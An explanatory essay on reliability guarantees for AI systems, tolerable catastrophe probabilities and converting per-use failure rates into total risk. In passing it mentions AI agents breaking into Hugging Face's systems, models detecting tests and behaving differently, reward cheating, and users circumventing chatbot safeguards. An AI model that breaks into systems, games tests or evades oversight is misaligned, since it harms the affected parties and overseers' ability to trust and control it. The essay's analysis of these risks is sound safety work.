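# Safety guarantees for deep-learning systems and the reliability that catastrophic risk demands

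## The question and the terms it needs

Deep learning is the technique behind most current AI systems. Engineers adjust a very large network of numbers, example by example, until its outputs are good enough to use. They then test the result, correct the faults they find and release it, often to millions of people. A safety guarantee for such a system is a justified claim that it will not fail in some stated way, or will fail that way no more often than a stated rate. Researchers disagree about how strong a guarantee is needed before building a system that could do irreparable damage, and about whether testing can ever provide it.

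### The argument and the people on either side of it

The case against relying on tests has five steps. Few people hold all five in exactly this form.

1. Some failures of a sufficiently capable AI system would be catastrophes: failures so large and irreversible that nobody gets to learn from them and repair the damage.
2. A widely used system acts an enormous number of times, and each act is another chance to fail.
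3. Tests and training can support a claim of only a few "nines" of reliability, say 99.9%, which is three nines.
4. So probabilistic methods cannot show that the total risk, meaning the probability of at least one catastrophe over all those uses, is low enough.
5. Therefore either mathematical proofs close the gap, or nobody should build the system.

Step 1 separates the problem from ordinary engineering. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. The paper presents this as a success for theory, but the engineers also had many collapsed bridges to examine. A catastrophe in the sense of step 1 would leave nobody able to examine failures in that way.

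Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, takes the bleakest view. He told the podcast The Great Simplification (2026) that controlling a superintelligence (an AI system far beyond human ability at any intellectual task) would take "a perpetual safety machine which will never, ever have a single slip up". He thinks no complex software can meet that standard, so he wants a permanent ban on building superintelligence. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the premises of an earlier podcast interview with him, so the wording is not his own. In their reconstruction, existential risks, unlike cybersecurity failures, allow no second chance, and permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. Yampolskiy also argued in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*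 (2016) that more computation can raise the probability that a proof or a program is free of errors, but never to 100%.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro share the fear but take the other branch of step 5. They argue in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible, so anyone who wants to be sure that an AI system never escapes should run only versions that provably cannot. Both men also co-wrote a slightly less demanding proposal, for "guaranteed safe" AI, with Dalrymple and others. The group holds that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a dangerous system, but would accept a proved upper limit on the probability of harm where a proof of safety is out of reach.

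Most opponents dispute step 1. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a list of claims deliberately stated without hedges, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that detection matters more than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, one whose goals diverge from ours. If he is right, many of the failures that worry Yampolskiy are recoverable, and systems whose failures are recoverable need far fewer nines of reliability. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has similarly argued that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs. Koçak and colleagues compared his reasoning with Yampolskiy's and found that both men treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on the current state of the technology. They disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether failures will be recoverable, which are matters of forecasting and causation that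 no calculation of failure rates will settle.

Some people who are as alarmed as Yampolskiy also reject the demand for provable safety. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer no to the question "Are you saying we need provably safe AI?" They say that real life cannot meet such a standard and that society should take justified risks. Their objection is that a superintelligence whose drives relate only loosely to its operator's intentions goes wrong by default. By that estimate, whether a system needs six or nine nines of reliability is irrelevant, because it would not reach even 90%, the first nine.

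Steps 3 and 4 concern what anyone can *show*, and a system might be perfectly safe even if nobody can show it. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise distinguish a world that merely turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to expect safety. A developer therefore cannot answer the argument by pointing out that nothing terrible has happened yet.

### Counting nines

Engineers have long rated services by their nines. A service with five nines of availability has a 0.00001 probability of being down, as John D. Cook explained in *Nines and sigmas* (2019), which comes to about five minutes a year. The mathematician Terence Tao proposed the same unit for risks of every sort in *Nines of safety: a proposed unit of measurement of risk* (2021). If *p* is the probability of the safe outcome, the number of nines *n* is

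*n* = −log₁₀(1 − *p*), or equivalently *p* = 1 − 10⁻ⁿ.

Each extra nine divides the probability of failure by ten.

| Nines | Probability of the safe outcome | Probability of failure | Average number of failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 in 10 | 100,000,000 |
| 2 | 99% | 1 in 100 | 10,000,000 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 99.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
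| 5 | 99.999% | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 6 | 99.9999% | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 7 | 99.99999% | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 8 | 99.999999% | 1 in 100 million | 10 |
| 9 | 99.9999999% | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

The number of nines can be a fraction. A 99.5% chance of safety is 2.3 nines, and the bridges went from 0.6 nines per decade to 2.4. Tao rounds to the nearest tenth because risk estimates seldom justify more precision. The scale also spreads out the values that matter, which are those near 100%. Going from 98% to 99% adds 0.3 nines, while going from 50% to 51% adds about 0.01.

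A count of nines, such as the three in "99.9% safe", means little unless it specifies the failure and the exposure. As Tao stresses, the same activity has fewer nines when more people take part or when it goes on longer. For a chatbot that answers a billion queries a day, three nines per query means about a million failures a day, while three nines per year means a 0.1% chance of any failure in a year. The basic quantity for an AI system is its failure rate per use, the probability that one query, decision or run ends in the specified failure.

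The number of nines needed depends on the stakes. In Tao's example, people happily consult weather forecasts that are wrong a quarter of the time (0.6 nines) but would refuse to board an aircraft with a one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing (three nines). He adds that infinitely many nines would be ideal, but that in practice one can expect only a finite number. Yampolskiy's demand for a machine that never slips up is a demand for infinitely many nines, which no bridge, vaccine or reactor meets. The more moderate demand, for many more nines than tests can show, is harder to dismiss.

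### Why a neural network is hard to reason about

A conventional program is a list of instructions that somebody wrote. In Yampolskiy's example of flight-scheduling software, a tester can list ways for the program to go wrong, such as a departure after the date the traveller has to arrive, and check for each. A neural network, which is a long chain of arithmetic, offers no such list. Numbers that encode the input (the pixels of a picture, the fragments of a sentence) enter a first layer of units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its own weights, adds up the products, and passes on the sum after a simple adjustment such as replacing a negative value with zero. Each layer feeds the next, and the last produces numbers that encode the output. The weights usually start out random. During training, a separate procedure compares the outputs with the wanted ones over a huge number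 of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The largest language models have many billions of weights, and everything such a model can do depends on how they combine. Nobody wrote down a rule such as "never help with a bioweapon" that a checker could look up and test.

Researchers may find that one cell in a network, which Yampolskiy calls a large matrix of numbers, responds to faces, but he told The Great Simplification that this gives no information about the network as a whole. Tegmark and Omohundro likewise consider the inner workings of language models far too messy for easy formal verification. Formal verification means proving mathematically, in a way a computer can check, that a system meets a specification, which is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. They propose letting networks discover useful algorithms, turning those into ordinary code that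 comes with a proof, and deploying the code in place of the network.

### Familiar conditions and unfamiliar ones

Reliability is how rarely a network fails under the conditions in which it was trained and tested. Robustness is how well its good behaviour holds up when those conditions change, so a network can be reliable without being robust. Such a change is called distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system received in training or testing and those it receives in use.

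Suppose a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in. That is decent evidence of a low failure rate on those roads, as long as other drivers behave as they did during the test. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that human drivers may grow more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. The test miles would then no longer represent the traffic the car faces, even though the car itself had not changed.

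Other shifts are more ordinary. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that research on fooling vision systems often allows the attacker only small mathematical changes to the image, while disturbances in practice come from rain, fog and people who modify the scene. It adds that in medicine each new patient might differ from everyone in the training data.

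Adversaries cause some distribution shifts. Dalrymple and colleagues note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got round its precautions within a day of its release. These users were searching for inputs that would make it fail, rather than drawing inputs at random. A more awkward possibility is that a system behaves well under test because it detects features found only in tests, and fails in use because those features are missing. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that one should assume distribution shift will occur, especially because the use of powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations. A count of nines from a test therefore holds only for inputs like those in the test, and a system with five nines this year could have one nine next year.

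### Four kinds of assurance

People who say "guarantee" may have any of four things in mind, and the strength of step 4 depends on which.

A worst-case proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. For example, we can prove without surveying anyone that at least two people in any group of 367 share a birthday, because the calendar has only 366 dates.

A proved bound on a probability also comes from deduction, but it limits the chance of failure rather than ruling failure out. If a bank picks a four-digit PIN at random, a thief who gets three guesses succeeds with a probability of 3 in 10,000. The PIN therefore gives the card's owner 3.5 nines of protection against that thief, a figure calculated without any data on actual thefts.

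Other guarantees hold only in the limit of more computation or data. Someone who looks for a lost ring by searching randomly chosen square metres of a field will, given unlimited time, search all of them. But this guarantee gives no figure for how much of the field is left when they have to stop. Some automated testing methods have the same property, in that they would cover every possible input if run forever.

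Ordinary testing gives an estimate from samples. A buyer who tastes twenty cherries from a large crate and finds them all good has learned something about the crate, provided they came from all through it and not from the top layer that the grower arranged. She has not learned very much, because a crate with one bad cherry in fifty would pass her test two times out of three.

Only the last of these is a *statistical guarantee*, a bound on the failure rate that is inferred from samples and holds, with a stated confidence, for inputs drawn as the samples were. The others are *non-statistical*, deduced from a description of the system and a set of assumptions. The word "probabilistic" in step 4 obscures this distinction. A bound like the one on the PIN concerns a probability but is not estimated from trials, so the limits of testing do not apply to it. Someone who accepts that tests support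 only a few nines can still hope to prove a bound of nine nines, without proving that failure is impossible. Dalrymple and colleagues rely on this possibility. Their definition of guaranteed safety even admits guarantees in the limit, though in ranking verification methods they reserve "strong" for those that at least measure how much remains unchecked after a finite time.

Deduction gives stronger guarantees than testing but tends to apply to fewer systems and properties. According to *Science of Safe AI*, testing and simulation give no formal guarantee, while formal verification gives one but works poorly on large systems and often cannot express properties that depend on meaning, such as whether advice is harmful.

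All deduction depends on its assumptions. If customers choose their own PINs, the bound of 3 in 10,000 no longer holds, because the thief will start with 1234 and the owner's year of birth. The arithmetic is still correct, but its assumptions no longer match the bank. Proofs about software assume that the chip works as its designers describe it, yet attackers have found ways to change a piece of computer memory without writing to it directly. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?* uses this example to show that real transistors are not mathematically perfect. Proofs also assume that the specification captures what people wanted. For this reason, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, separates verification (whether the builders built the system right) from validation (whether they built the right system). A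 proof about harm in the outside world also needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs change its surroundings, and that model may be wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every strategy for safe AI depends on beliefs about the real world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to people who prefer testing, because testing often relies on an unstated assumption that future inputs will resemble past ones. However, it doesn't provide the certainty that Yampolskiy asked for.

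## Setting the number of nines to demand

No one can be certain that a dangerous machine is safe, so anyone who builds one accepts some risk. How much risk to accept is a value judgement, and it comes before any calculation about single queries or runs. Other industries have made such judgements for decades, and many proposals for AI start from them.

### What other industries tolerate

The forum post *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* collects limits from engineering standards and regulators in many fields. Its author used a language model to help with the research, so anyone relying on a limit should check it in the original source. The table shows a selection.

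| Field and source | Failure | Highest tolerated probability | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aircraft, US (AC 25.1309-1) | A failure condition that normally destroys the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | per flight hour |
| Nuclear reactors, US (OECD comparison) | Core damage | 1 in 10,000 | per year |
| Nuclear reactors, France (OECD comparison) | Core damage | 1 in 100,000 | per year |
| Nuclear reactors, France (OECD comparison) | Large release of radioactivity | 1 in 10 million | per year |
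| Homes and most other buildings, US (ASCE/SEI 7-22) | Sudden failure that spreads through the structure | about 1 in 1.4 million | per year |
| Ordinary buildings, Europe (EN 1990) | Structural failure | about 1 in 780,000 | per year |
| Ordinary buildings, Europe (EN 1990) | Structural failure | about 1 in 14,000 | per 50 years |
| Safety electronics, top level (IEC 61508) | Failure of a function needed at most once a year | 1 in 10,000 | per demand |
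| Safety electronics, top level (IEC 61508) | Dangerous failure of a function in frequent or constant use | 1 in 100 million | per hour |

The European standard for railway signalling, EN 50129, uses the same safety levels as IEC 61508. At the top level, both require that each function fail dangerously less than once per 100 million hours.

The aircraft rule and the French rule for core damage set nearly the same limit, though the aircraft rule looks ten thousand times stricter to a reader who ignores the last column. One chance in a billion per hour, over the 8,760 hours in a year, comes to about one in 114,000. The two entries for safety electronics are also roughly equal. A function that is needed once a year and fails one time in 10,000 has a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, and one that runs all year with a 1 in 100 million chance of failure per hour has a yearly risk of 1 in 11,400. The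 same European building has 5.9 nines over one year and 4.1 over fifty.

The limits also differ in scope, since the aircraft figure applies to each failure condition separately. Regulators' guidance derives it from aviation's existing safety record, which was about one serious accident per million flight hours. Faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents, so the budget for all system faults together was one in ten million per hour. The guidance then assumed about a hundred potentially catastrophic conditions, a number it describes as arbitrary, and divided the budget among them. Each condition therefore has a limit of one in a billion per hour, or nine nines.

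Aviation's present safety record is a different measure again, because it covers all causes and is counted per flight. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak puts it at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, or seven nines. He adds that the industry took 50 years to cut deaths per passenger-kilometre roughly a hundredfold.

Regulators also consider who is exposed. According to *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, American launch rules allow a risk of one in a million per launch to the most endangered member of the public, but one in 100,000 to the most endangered worker on the operation. The stricter limit applies to people under the flight path who, unlike the workers, did not choose to be exposed.

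### Scaling the figures up to human extinction

Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has proposed the best-known limit of this kind. As quoted in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if one in ten million per year is acceptable for a nuclear meltdown, the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. In testimony reported by PC Gamer, he put the figure closer to one in 100 million per year, which is eight nines per year.

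Russell's starting point of one in ten million is stricter than most nuclear regulation. A meltdown is core damage, and the national figures for core damage in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 per year. France and Russia use one in ten million as the limit for a large release of radioactivity, which is a much rarer event. If Russell had started from the American figure for core damage and kept his factor of ten to a hundred, he would have reached five or six nines.

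The factor itself is very lenient, though, if lives are what count. Suppose a large release eventually killed 10,000 people. At one in ten million per year, a reactor would then cause an expected 0.001 deaths a year. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so holding it to the same expected toll requires a probability of

0.001 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³ per year,

which is almost 13 nines. Or one could compare AI with the whole nuclear industry instead of one reactor. With some 400 reactors in the world the allowance grows 400-fold, and the answer drops to a little over ten nines. American dam regulators use guidelines of this general shape, in which the tolerated probability falls as the possible death toll rises. Nobody designed those for an event that kills everyone, and they put no value on the people who would otherwise have been born later.

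So the nuclear analogy can support anything from five to thirteen nines per year. Russell's eight is reasonable, but it comes from a judgement about how much worse extinction is than a meltdown rather than from the arithmetic.

Russell's comparison with current risk also has a units problem. The article that quotes him reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the probability of catastrophic harm from AI at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. Russell concludes that AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow. Dividing 10% by one in 100 million gives ten million, but the executives' odds have no stated period, while his limit is per year. If the 10% were spread over ten years, it would be about 1% a year, a million times over the limit. Even if Russell's limit were a thousand times less strict, the stated odds would still be far above it.

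The atomic bomb is closer to AI in one respect, since the feared accident would have been global. Before the first test, physicists worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance had exceeded about three in a million, or 5.5 nines of safety for a single event. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), including Max Tegmark, call the probability that a race to build artificial general intelligence ends in loss of control of the Earth the "Compton constant", and want developers to calculate it. Tegmark's own estimate was about 90%. The constant is an estimate of the risk, not a limit on it, so a company that published its Compton constant would still have to say what value would make it stop, as Compton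 did.

A small group tends to choose the acceptable risk for everybody, as a few people in a wartime project did with Compton's limit. Russell objects that AI executives are doing the same, and accuses them of playing Russian roulette with humanity, as Bove (2026) reported in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*. Airline passengers can stay at home, and nuclear operators can carry insurance against at least some accidents, but nobody can opt out of extinction or be compensated for it. That is a good reason to apply the limits for an unwilling public rather than those for workers.

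### Writing the limit down in advance

Somebody still has to adopt and use the number that analogies suggest. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) examined how this could work in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. A risk threshold limits risk directly. In their example, an AI system must not raise the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. A capability threshold instead limits what a system can be able to do without further safeguards.

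They consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because risk is what people care about, but much harder to evaluate reliably. They therefore recommend that a company first define its risk thresholds, use them to set its capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for day-to-day decisions. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to decide how much risk is tolerable.

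This leaves the blanks in the example unfilled, which is defensible in a paper about method, but the wording of the example matters. Every developer can meet a limit on the *increase* in risk that one system causes while the total climbs, since ten systems that each add a tenth of a percentage point add about one point together. A limit on total risk avoids this, but developers then have to divide a common risk budget among themselves, as the aviation regulators divided theirs among failure conditions.

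Some people who want very strict safety distrust numerical limits altogether. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* warns against rules that demand "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments", and favors the British principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under that principle, a developer must keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth, even if the system already meets a numerical limit.

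Nuclear history gives this worry some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* (2023), on a history of American reactor safety, describes a study that the Atomic Energy Commission sponsored to reassure the public. One commissioner said in 1973 that he opposed publishing it if it showed even one death. In January 1974 the Commission's chair told Congress that the odds of a significant meltdown were below one in a million. Experience soon undermined the most optimistic predictions, although the study's method later helped make reactors safer. But "reasonably practicable" has the opposite weakness, because a developer can do everything practicable and still have a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone. An extinction risk therefore requires a limit on its probability as well as a duty to keep improving.

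### Counting the cost of not building

All the limits so far count only the harm from a catastrophe and leave out what people lose if nobody builds the system. The Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed both in a simple model in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), and the reliability it calls for is far below eight nines.

Suppose AI makes incomes grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, for as long as society keeps using it to drive growth. After *T* years income has multiplied by *c* = e^(0.1*T*), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−0.01*T*). If *u*(*c*) is the satisfaction from a year of life at income *c*, and *u*′(*c*) is the extra satisfaction from a little more income, society should stop when another year's growth is worth exactly what another year's danger costs:

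0.1 · *c* · *u*′(*c*) = 0.01 · *u*(*c*), or equivalently *u*(*c*) ÷ (*c* · *u*′(*c*)) = 10.

The left side of the second equation is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. Jones takes it to be about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

The tolerable risk depends heavily on how fast the value of life rises with income. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction (the logarithmic case), the value of life reaches 10 when the logarithm of income has risen by 4. That takes 40 years, by which time people are 55 times richer and have run a total risk of 33%, or half a nine. If each doubling adds only half as much satisfaction as the one before, the value of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 after four and a half years. Society stops then, with incomes up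 57% and a total risk of 4.4%. Changing the assumption about how much satisfaction extra income brings therefore cuts the tolerable risk more than sevenfold, and nobody has observed an average income 55 times today's to test that assumption against.

Jones also found that people should accept much more risk if AI lets them live longer as well as making them richer. An extra car does little for somebody who already has three, but extra years of life are the same kind of good as the years extinction would take away.

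The philosopher Nick Bostrom pushed this consideration furthest in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and prefers risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, the condition being ordinary ageing and disease. In his simplest calculation, people now alive have about 40 years left on average, and would have about 1,400 if superintelligence brought everyone's risk of dying down to that of a healthy young adult. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of catastrophe is below

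1 − 40 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 97%.

As a safety requirement, that is about a hundredth of a nine.

The calculation is sound, but it compares building superintelligence now with never building it, when the practical alternative is usually to build it later with better safeguards. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would have saved nearly all of them, a year's delay is justified only if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.75 percentage points. A year of safety work that cut the risk from 20% to 15% would easily justify the delay, but a year in which nobody learned anything would not. Bostrom's fuller models include safety progress, and under many assumptions the best policy in them is to move quickly to the capability and then pause briefly before full deployment.

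Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who already exist. If future generations count equally and would number a thousand times the present population, a year's delay is worthwhile once it lowers the risk by about seven in a million. So the dispute between Bostrom and people who demand many nines is mostly about whose lives to count and how fast safety research works, and has little to do with engineering.

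Counting other dangers can raise the tolerable risk further. If pandemics and wars carried a yearly extinction risk of one in a thousand, and superintelligence would remove it, then never building it would carry a risk of about 10% over a century. But a ten-year delay would carry a risk of only about 1%. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* denies that humanity faces any looming threat that only superintelligence could avert. A developer who claims otherwise has to provide evidence, since the whole case for urgency depends on that claim. A similar argument is that if one careful company stops, a careless one will build the system anyway. That may justify a company in continuing, but it doesn't make the total risk tolerable, and it is a reason for rules that bind all companies.

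The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient decides for herself whether to accept a 20% chance of dying. A developer of superintelligence would impose the risk on eight billion people, many of whom would refuse it, including some who would gain on average. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he would accept some expected damage from AI training if it stayed well within the developer's ability to pay and the developer did pay, but he considers unbounded damage very different. The damage from a catastrophe is unbounded, so a developer cannot justify risking one by promising to cover the losses.

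### What developers and governments commit to now

AI researchers and executives talk freely about the probability of catastrophe. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that leading researchers put the odds at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. The companies' formal commitments describe risk with adjectives instead of numbers. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation organisation METR, described the purpose of such policies as keeping risks "at an acceptable level". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) commits the company not to deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". For the next level, "Critical", the same wording applies during development. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its own models called that risk very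 low but not completely negligible.

The wording has not become more exact in 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. At each stage, OpenAI asks whether the combined protections are "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the answer, and a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation may oversee it. OpenAI had said in September that the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior*. The six incident reports published with this statement did not indicate how often such behaviour occurred. Without a rate or a limit, an outsider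 cannot check whether "sufficient" means a reliability of two nines or seven.

On 28 September, two months after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is difficult to make a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

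The guidelines themselves are fairly specific. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the technical ones. Developers should:

- clean the training tasks so that models do not earn rewards by cheating
- track whether models recognise that they are under test, and set levels at which this blocks the run
- hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders, so that training does not teach it to disguise that reasoning
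- attack their own sandboxes, the sealed environments in which models run, using partly trained versions of the new model
- monitor the agents live and keep records that nobody can alter.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, describes the management rules OpenAI proposed for frontier AI training runs. Several senior leaders review the safety case, and each can veto the run. Those in charge of the run are held accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

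OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude both internal and public deployment. Mowshowitz, who outlined them heading by heading, thinks full compliance would put the industry far ahead of where it is now but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced intelligence. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. His outline has no heading for a maximum probability of catastrophe. This is a serious gap, because a safety case is an argument that a system is *acceptably* safe and cannot determine what is acceptable. Under the guidelines, the executives with a veto decide that for each run, each by their own standard.

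OpenAI's leaders have since proposed common standards for the industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to cross an agreed level of capability. They also say that society should decide how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Koessler and colleagues had recommended capability thresholds too, but wanted a risk threshold to determine where they lie, which this proposal lacks. Capability would be measured by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and by other evaluations. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal also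 leaves open how the standards would be enforced.

Governments have not set this number either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, describes how the company plans to comply with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's AI Act. The California law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. The code of practice that accompanies the European act asks developers to define and justify their own criteria for accepting a risk. Developers of frontier AI in both jurisdictions still choose their own limits, whereas a French reactor operator works to a limit of one large release in ten million years.

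## Converting a failure rate per use into total risk

Developers measure failures per query or per run, but the limits that matter to everyone else apply to a year or to a technology's whole lifetime. The conversion takes a few lines of algebra, and much of the alarm about AI systems not being reliable enough starts with it. The algebra is correct only if every use has the same probability of failure, independent of the others. That assumption is roughly true for some AI failures and badly wrong for others.

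### The formulas

Suppose each use fails with probability *p*, and no use affects another. One use goes well with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* uses all go well with that probability multiplied by itself *n* times. The total risk *R*, the chance of at least one failure, is therefore

*R* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

When *p* is small, 1 − *p* is almost exactly e^(−*p*), which gives a handier version:

*R* ≈ 1 − e^(−*np*).

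The product *np* is the average number of failures. If it equals 1, the total risk is 63% rather than 100%, because the system will sometimes fail two or more times and sometimes not at all. If *np* is far below 1, the total risk is nearly equal to *np*.

To find the failure rate that a given total risk allows, turn the formula round:

*p* = −ln(1 − *R*) ÷ *n*.

Suppose we want a 99% chance of no failures in a trillion uses. The total risk *R* is then 0.01, and dividing −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005, by 10¹² gives a failure rate of about 10⁻¹⁴ per use. That is one failure in 100 trillion uses, or fourteen nines of reliability.

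There is a shortcut. For a small total risk, *p* is roughly *R* ÷ *n*, and taking logarithms of both sides gives

nines needed per use ≈ nines wanted in total + log₁₀ *n*.

Here that is 2 + 12 = 14. Every tenfold increase in use costs one more nine.

### How many uses there are

One popular product can reach a trillion uses in months. OpenAI (2025) reported that people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day in July 2025, and soon afterwards the company's count passed 3 billion. At that time, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week. By December 2026, more than 1.2 billion did, according to Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026), a Russian report citing Bloomberg. If messages have grown in line with users, people now send about five billion a day, or 1.8 trillion a year. The total may well be higher, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT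 adoption has expanded* found that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start.

The table takes five billion messages a day for a year.

| Nines per message | Average number of failures in a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,800 | practically certain |
| 11 | 18 | practically certain |
| 12 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 13 | 0.18 | 17% |
| 14 | 0.018 | 1.8% |
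| 15 | 0.0018 | 0.18% |

Russell's limit of one catastrophe in 100 million years would need 8 + 12.3, or about 20 nines per message.

What counts as a use is partly a matter of choice. Pichai (2026) said in *I/O 2026* that Google's products were processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens (fragments of text or other data that a model handles) a month. If we called every thousand tokens one use, Google alone would have about 107 billion uses a day. That is some twenty times the ChatGPT figure, but it adds only 1.3 to the number of nines required, because that number grows with the logarithm of *n*. A rough count of uses is therefore good enough, and the other assumptions matter far more.

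### A catastrophe every 11.6 days

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that society will demand at least nine nines of reliability from any high-impact AI, or at most one failure per billion decisions, and that even this would be far too little. An AI that makes 1,000 decisions a second makes a billion in about 11.6 days. At one failure per billion decisions, it would fail about 31 times a year on average, and Yao counts each of these failures as catastrophic.

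The rate of 1,000 decisions a second is a modest assumption, chosen for illustration. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* puts ChatGPT's 2025 traffic at roughly 29,000 messages a second. At that rate, nine nines of reliability would mean a failure every nine or ten hours.

The 11.6-day example starts from an error rate and treats every error as a catastrophe, although Yao defines the two differently earlier in the paper. Alignment error is, for example, the share of inputs on which a system does any harm at all, while a catastrophe is harm above a critical threshold. Most errors are not catastrophes. If they were, a chatbot that handles billions of messages a day would have caused one on its first busy day.

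Let *f* be the fraction of failures that grow into catastrophes. The total risk of catastrophe is then

*R* = 1 − (1 − *fp*)ⁿ,

and each factor of ten in *f* saves one nine. If one failure in a million becomes a catastrophe, Yao's system causes one about every 32,000 years. American regulators tolerate a higher yearly probability of core damage in a reactor. Russell would still reject it for extinction, by a factor of about three thousand.

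Nobody knows *f* for future systems, but it surely depends on what the system can reach. A chatbot's dangerous answer does little harm unless someone with the skill, materials and intent acts on it, and that person may get caught. An agent that operates a power grid can cause harm directly. So *f* rises with capability and access, and a developer who estimated it from chat logs could underestimate it for autonomous agents by many orders of magnitude. Barak's view that detection matters more than prevention is in effect a bet that *f* can stay small even for very capable systems.

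### Copies that fail together

All copies of a model share the same weights, so an input that causes one copy to fail will often cause the rest to fail too. Suppose a million copies read the same false report of a war on the same morning, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of taking drastic action. If the copies fail independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one takes drastic action, but more than four or five will rarely do so. If they all respond identically, the chance of any failure drops to one in a million, but a failure would involve all million copies at once.

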